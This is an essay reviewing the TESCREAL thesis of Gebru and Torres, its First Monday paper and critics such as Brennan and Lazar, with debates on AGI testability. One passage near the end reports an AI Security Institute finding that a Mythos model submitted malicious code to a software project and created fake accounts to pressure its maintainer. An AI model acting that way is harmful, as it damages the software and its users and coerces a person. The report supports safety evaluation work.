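In December, Torres's Truthdig essay *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* discussed the week in November when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. Journalists had reported this as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Torres thought "longtermists" was a better name for the first side, because effective altruism is a broad movement that began with global poverty and still includes many people with little interest in AGI.

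Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, who writes as "Beff Jezos", bases his programme on thermodynamics. He argues that the universe moves towards greater disorder and that living things speed this up by using energy. Intelligent life does it faster, and a civilisation spread across galaxies would do it faster still, so he thinks humanity ought to build one. Torres points out that this jumps from what happens to what should happen. Longtermists want to maximise value instead of energy use, but Torres thinks the two futures would look nearly the same, full of conscious machines and spread across space. E/acc also takes its faith in markets from Extropianism and its "technocapital singularity" from singularitarianism. Torres concludes that the two camps are having a "family dispute", and that the acronym needs neither "e/acc" nor a "D" for doomers because both are variants of what it already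 names.

Some doomers agree that the gap is small. Rob Bensinger, who works at the institute Yudkowsky founded, said that "doomer" was simply the word for someone who favours acceleration except for weapons, AI-enabled warfare and the like. The institute's original mission was to accelerate towards AI. To show how close the camps are, Torres imagines a map five feet across, with e/acc and EA an inch apart and AI ethics, Gebru's field, about three feet away. Torres would be right if the map showed hopes for the year 3000, but on a map of who wants governments to restrain AI companies now, Gebru and Yudkowsky would both be far from Verdon.

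### The charge of conspiracy theory

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes published an early objection, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, in June 2023. They argued that the label works as a left-wing conspiracy theory and lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and both men object from the left. They discussed the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), along with the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives. They seem to want the left to keep its own hopes for technology, which is harder if transhumanism is defined as a creed of billionaires and eugenicists.

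A conspiracy theory usually involves a secret plan, and Torres alleges nothing secret. The June essay relies on published books, public investments and movements that openly share members. Torres later called the charge "risible", arguing that TESCREAL is a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced Silicon Valley's worldview. The charge has some merit in a looser sense, since Torres wrote that little in current AI makes sense without the TESCREAL framework, and a theory that explains nearly everything through one network of people deserves suspicion. It applies better to Troy, who went from a list of philosophies to Putin's agenda in one column. *Against TESCREALISM*, a Substack post, doesn't call TESCREAL a conspiracy theory but makes the related complaint that anyone can discredit an idea by putting it into an arbitrary set with worse ones.

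Torres also replied that Sennesh and Hughes had written before Gebru or Torres had published anything on the subject or given "a single talk explaining the TESCREAL concept". The part about talks is wrong, because Gebru had explained all seven ideologies at Middlebury in April. Torres's claim that the two critics had few sources besides social media posts is better supported, since the essay of 15 June had not yet appeared.

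That essay offers an answer to the complaint about incompatible philosophies, although Torres didn't write it as a reply. Torres compares the ideologies to suburbs that have sprawled into each other until nobody can find the borders. Each grew out of earlier ones, and the same people often shaped several. This answers the charge that the set is arbitrary, but ideologies with a common ancestor can still contradict each other. Torres says the Extropians wanted free markets to solve every problem, while many longtermists want governments to control AGI. In December, Torres argued that these longtermists are mostly libertarians who make an exception for a few dangerous technologies. That may be true of Yudkowsky, who came out of the Extropian movement, but it poorly describes an effective altruist who was drawn in by Singer's arguments about poverty.

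## The First Monday paper of April 2024 and its restatements up to 2026

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence" in April 2024, thirteen months after Torres had said it was under review. It appeared in *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet (volume 29, number 4, doi 10.5210/fm.v29i4.13636). Some citations date it 1 April and others 14 April. The 1st was a Monday, so it is probably the issue date, and the journal may have posted the article on the 14th.

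Gebru and Torres kept revising for months, though it is unclear what the reviewers asked for. The published text appears to cover an event from December 2023, according to Globaia's guide to it.

People often date the First Monday paper to 2023. Religion News Service does, and DAIR says that Gebru and Torres coined the word "in 2023 in their paper", which is true only of the draft. Anyone who criticised the thesis before April 2024 was responding to talks, tweets and magazine essays.

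### From Galton to AGI

Gebru and Torres set out to identify the ideologies behind the AGI race. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they relied on writings by leading figures, journalists' reports about money and projects, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres begin with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that well-chosen marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. California sterilised people it judged "unfit" from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template. Galton also wrote a utopian novel in which people had to pass psychometric tests before they could have children. The novel is useful to Gebru and Torres because it combines mental testing with utopia, as they think the TESCREAL movement does.

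Gebru and Torres then name four properties that the seven ideologies share. One is a common history and overlapping communities, and another is influence, especially in the technology industry. Torres had already listed both in a Twitter thread in March 2023. The paper replaces the thread's "linked worldviews" with eschatology, meaning beliefs about humanity's ultimate fate, whether utopia or apocalypse. The fourth property, discriminatory attitudes, is new.

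The paper's best new evidence of such attitudes is a score called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested it for rating people. Someone with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn any. People working on AI scored highest, while those working on poverty or climate change scored low. The score shows that some effective altruists were willing to rank people's usefulness partly by IQ. It is stronger evidence about the movement than Bostrom's 1996 email, because an organisation designed it, and did so much later. But it was a trial, and it had nothing to do with race or with who should have children.

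The paper also complicates Torres's earlier statement that Goertzel, the Cosmist, named AGI. Goertzel co-edited the 2007 book that popularised the term, but Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the name to him. Goertzel did say he wanted "transhuman AGI", so the book still connects transhumanism to the industry's goal.

### People and money

A table in the paper assigns people and organisations to the ideologies. Globaia has published a version that names 18 people. Bostrom appears under four ideologies and Yudkowsky under three, while MacAskill, Max More and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord appear under two each. The other 13 appear under only one. These counts understate the overlap, since Goertzel is listed only as a Cosmist although he also took part in the Extropian movement. Even so, they fit poorly with Globaia's own remark that the bundle is "largely the same people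 wearing different hats". A few well-connected thinkers link the groups, and most of the funders listed have one affiliation.

The funding is easier to check. Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the institute that Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from Bankman-Fried's companies, and probably would not have grown as quickly without him. OpenAI is a more mixed case because Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion by 2023, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant.

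Globaia's list also includes a much weaker link, a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant listed under xAI. The money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

Altman's own account is better evidence of why the founders first wanted AGI, because money can't show their motives. Religion News Service quotes him as crediting Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and calling him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky now wants the whole industry to stop, but he could still have inspired OpenAI's founding.

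Gebru and Torres argue that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI, but they acknowledge that some of the people trying to build it don't hold them. Many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies. The thesis is therefore about whoever sets the goals and pays for the work, and an engineer who knows nothing of Cosmism doesn't refute it. Counting believers among a company's staff wouldn't prove it either, so Gebru and Torres need evidence about decisions, such as Altman's remark.

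### The harms, and who causes them

Gebru and Torres argue that the race already hurts people, and hurts marginalised groups most. General-purpose models need enormous amounts of energy, and the environmental harm falls disproportionately on communities already facing the climate crisis. The models also need more data than their builders can inspect. Developers used LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images, to help train image generators with millions of users. The collection's makers then withdrew it in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.

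A less familiar example is Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages and lost funding because investors believed one model could do everything. Its chief technology officer said that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages.

Gebru and Torres also object that a company can call itself an "AI safety" organisation while selling unsafe products by saying it is protecting humanity from extinction. As an example of such talk about extinction, they cite Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

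Some of these harms don't depend on the ideologies, since a company can sell image generators without any interest in posthumans. Lesan's investors were thinking of Meta as well as OpenAI. In Tribune, Torres wrote that the big AI companies, with the possible exception of Meta, "emerge directly out of the TESCREAL movement", but added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is a transhumanist too. If Meta does the same damage as OpenAI, ordinary competition probably explains much of it.

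### Why a system for everything can't be tested

Gebru had called AGI inherently unsafe in her 2023 keynote. The *First Monday* paper bases this claim on what a safety test requires. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, a paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the requirement with a term from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which is a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. Engineers look for hazards within those conditions and tell people not to use the system outside them.

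Suppose a team builds a phone app to detect one disease in cassava leaves. The team limits the app to photographs of single cassava leaves, taken in daylight with the phones that local farmers own, and decides that it may miss at most 5 per cent of diseased leaves. The team then tests the app on 400 such photographs of diseased leaves, and it misses 8, or 2 per cent. With a sample of this size, the true miss rate is very probably below 4 per cent, so the app passes. The test doesn't show how the app performs on maize, but the team can warn farmers of that or make the app reject maize leaves.

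The 2 per cent is meaningful only because the photographs are a fair sample of the uses the team described, and nobody can draw a fair sample without such a description. Meta advertised Galactica, a language model it released in 2022, as able to "summarize academic papers, solve math problems", and more. Testers could have measured its error rate on mathematics, but they could not have predicted from that rate how it would answer a question about eating crushed glass. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on that and other subjects, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days.

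Gebru and Torres conclude, as Gebru had in her talks, that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. Some people who want AGI safety accept their premise but draw a different conclusion. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, an engineer recalls that everyone at their old firm knew exactly what each part was supposed to do, such as output a measurement every so many milliseconds with limited noise. Nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that runs a company, and the engineer calls this "the whole point", since people would want an AGI for work they can't specify in advance. The cassava app is safer, but it can't replace a system that works out what needs doing. Testing theory can't settle whether to give up that ambition, because the answer depends on how much one expects to gain from it.

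Developers in 2026 often design their tests around a harm rather than a use. In November, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Testers also give models realistic tasks and watch what they do. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that an earlier Mythos model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

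Tests like these partly address Gebru and Torres's objection, because they can reveal serious dangers in a model even when nobody has listed its uses. But a developer can't use them to estimate how often the model will fail across everything people ask of it, the way the cassava team could estimate its app's failure rate. More capable models have the same problem, because even if they make fewer mistakes, they still have no list of intended uses.

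The recommendation has found support on grounds other than the history of eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) urges researchers to choose specific engineering goals, and it cites Gebru and Torres among several critics of the motives and values behind AGI.

### Brennan on disagreements and thought experiments

Ozy Brennan's June 2024 article in the magazine *Asterisk* appeared two months after the paper but mostly addresses Torres's essays. Brennan concedes that the acronym is useful for naming what Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume, which is that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. An outsider may miss these assumptions, much as a medieval peasant would need someone to explain that Republicans and Democrats both accept elections and free speech.

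But people who share the premises of a debate can still disagree about nearly everything in it. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks that delay kills people whom AI could have saved. In 2026, Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or build a shell of machines around the Sun.

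Brennan thinks the real dispute with longtermists is about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought climate change was the largest extinction risk should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more dangerous, and someone who cares only about people alive today would do the same if they expected AI to kill everyone within 30 years.

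*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people define AGI, similarly argues that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is".

Torres has two replies. In an FAQ published at about the same time as Brennan's article, they denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a TESCREAList, and said that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare are not. Torres thus concedes Brennan's point about ordinary members, though the reply is hard to reconcile with the looser of Torres's 2023 definitions. Torres's other reply, from December 2023, is that doomers and accelerationists are having a family dispute. Brennan half agrees, joking that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

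Brennan's other main complaint is that Torres treats thought experiments as plans. Moral philosophers invent repugnant cases, such as a choice between saving one child or ten embryos from a fire, to find out where their principles fail. Longtermist philosophers generally regard the argument that a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify killing people as a paradox, and some have tried to find the flaw in it. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument past a certain point "getting off the crazy train". Open Philanthropy still splits its money between people alive now and people in the future.

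Brennan admits that Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their philosophy, and that "there, of course, comes the danger". Brennan also admits that nobody has a principled rule for when to stop following an argument to its conclusions. Torres's worry is therefore reasonable, but Brennan is right that evidence for it has to come from what people do. Bankman-Fried is the obvious example, and Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud.

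Torres doesn't seem to have answered this complaint directly. The closest thing to an answer is a founding text of longtermism by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which they cited as evidence to Tribune in 2025. Beckstead argued that, on longtermist assumptions, saving lives in rich countries should take priority over saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries can do more to shape the far future. Torres is entitled to cite this against the theory, since it is an argument about whom to help rather than an imaginary case about embryos or eyelashes. It would count against the movement if donors had followed it, but Brennan's point about Open Philanthropy suggests that a major donor has not.

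Brennan also uses the argument against Torres, who has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and supports a moratorium on AI. Brennan doesn't see how anyone could enforce a moratorium without some threat of force, which is what Torres condemns in Yudkowsky. Torres should answer this objection, but the four claims behind the acronym don't depend on the answer.

### Lazar on what the history leaves out

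Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, made a different objection in Religion News Service's article of May 2026. He called the account "highly polemical" and said it ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. He added that few scholars had engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them.

Torres answered that the framework is "relatively new", that people use it more and more, and that what counts as polemic depends on the reader. They also called the movement dangerous and often racist, and said people have good reason to be upset about it. This reply may excuse the tone, but it doesn't address the missing history.

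The paper does cover some of that history, including the 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI research. But the proposal supports Lazar's argument, since it came two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism. Gebru and Torres can still argue that the movement revived the goal after most researchers had given it up, but that is a narrower claim than tracing the goal itself to eugenics.

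### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Torres was later more specific about profit, in the Tribune interview of July 2025. They said that commitment to capitalism drives much of what people like Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Amazon do, and that utopian ideologies are "the other half of the explanatory picture". But they attributed the founding of the AI companies "almost entirely" to the ideologies. This account fits the evidence better than the 2023 claim that the bundle is as integral to the race as profit.

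Torres has become more alarmed about extinction. In 2023 they doubted that AGI could cause it. At a Data & Society event, *Resisting Predatory Data* (2025), they said that "techno-eugenics" was a likelier and greater existential threat than an asteroid, though large asteroids hit the Earth so rarely that a likelier threat could still be improbable. A year later they told Religion News Service that even if the AGI race went as well as it could, humanity would end up "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

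Brennan objects that this makes transhumanists sound as though they want people to die, when Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have ever met. Brennan and Torres are partly talking about different things. If everyone alive chose to upload their mind to a computer, *Homo sapiens* would end. Brennan thinks an upload with their memories and personality could still be Ozy Brennan, so nobody need have died. Anyone who thinks an upload is only a copy would say that everyone had died. Torres can fairly say that transhumanists accept the end of the species, but not that they want anyone to die.

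The charge fits e/acc better. Torres told Religion News Service that e/acc belongs in the bundle although it has no letter in the acronym, as they had argued in December 2023. They still describe the bundle as a secular religion, now large enough for a "clash of eschatologies". An early e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Yudkowsky would be unlikely to endorse that statement, so the example that best supports Torres's claim about extinction also supports Brennan's claim about disagreement.

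Torres has also written an entry on TESCREAL for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*, which Religion News Service described as forthcoming in May 2026. A bibliographic database now lists it with an abstract and a DOI, so it is probably out, though the listing has no date. In the abstract, Torres traces the movement to the early 1990s, with roots in eugenics and in nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, even though the "C" in the acronym stands for "modern" cosmism, as distinct from the Russian kind. Torres also summarises the movement's reasoning as a duty to build AGI "as quickly as possible" while keeping it under control, which describes Altman better than Yudkowsky. Torres recommends the framework because it deals with the "root causes" of the AGI race instead of its consequences for society.

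Gebru has continued to discuss those consequences and who is responsible for them. At the Data & Society event, she complained that people now ask what a superintelligence will do instead of what its builders are doing, such as amassing power and taking data. On Gil Duran's podcast, in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she said that "magical machine gods don't exist" and returned to her 2023 point about billionaires who promise utopia and warn of apocalypse. She thinks their coded message is that "the good guys", meaning themselves, must control the machine.

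In the same interview, published on 5 November 2026, Gebru said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger ahead of their stock-market listings and were now using it as an excuse not to list. Anthropic went public two weeks later, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), so she was wrong that it was looking for an excuse not to list. Her book, *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, is due in the United States in February 2027.
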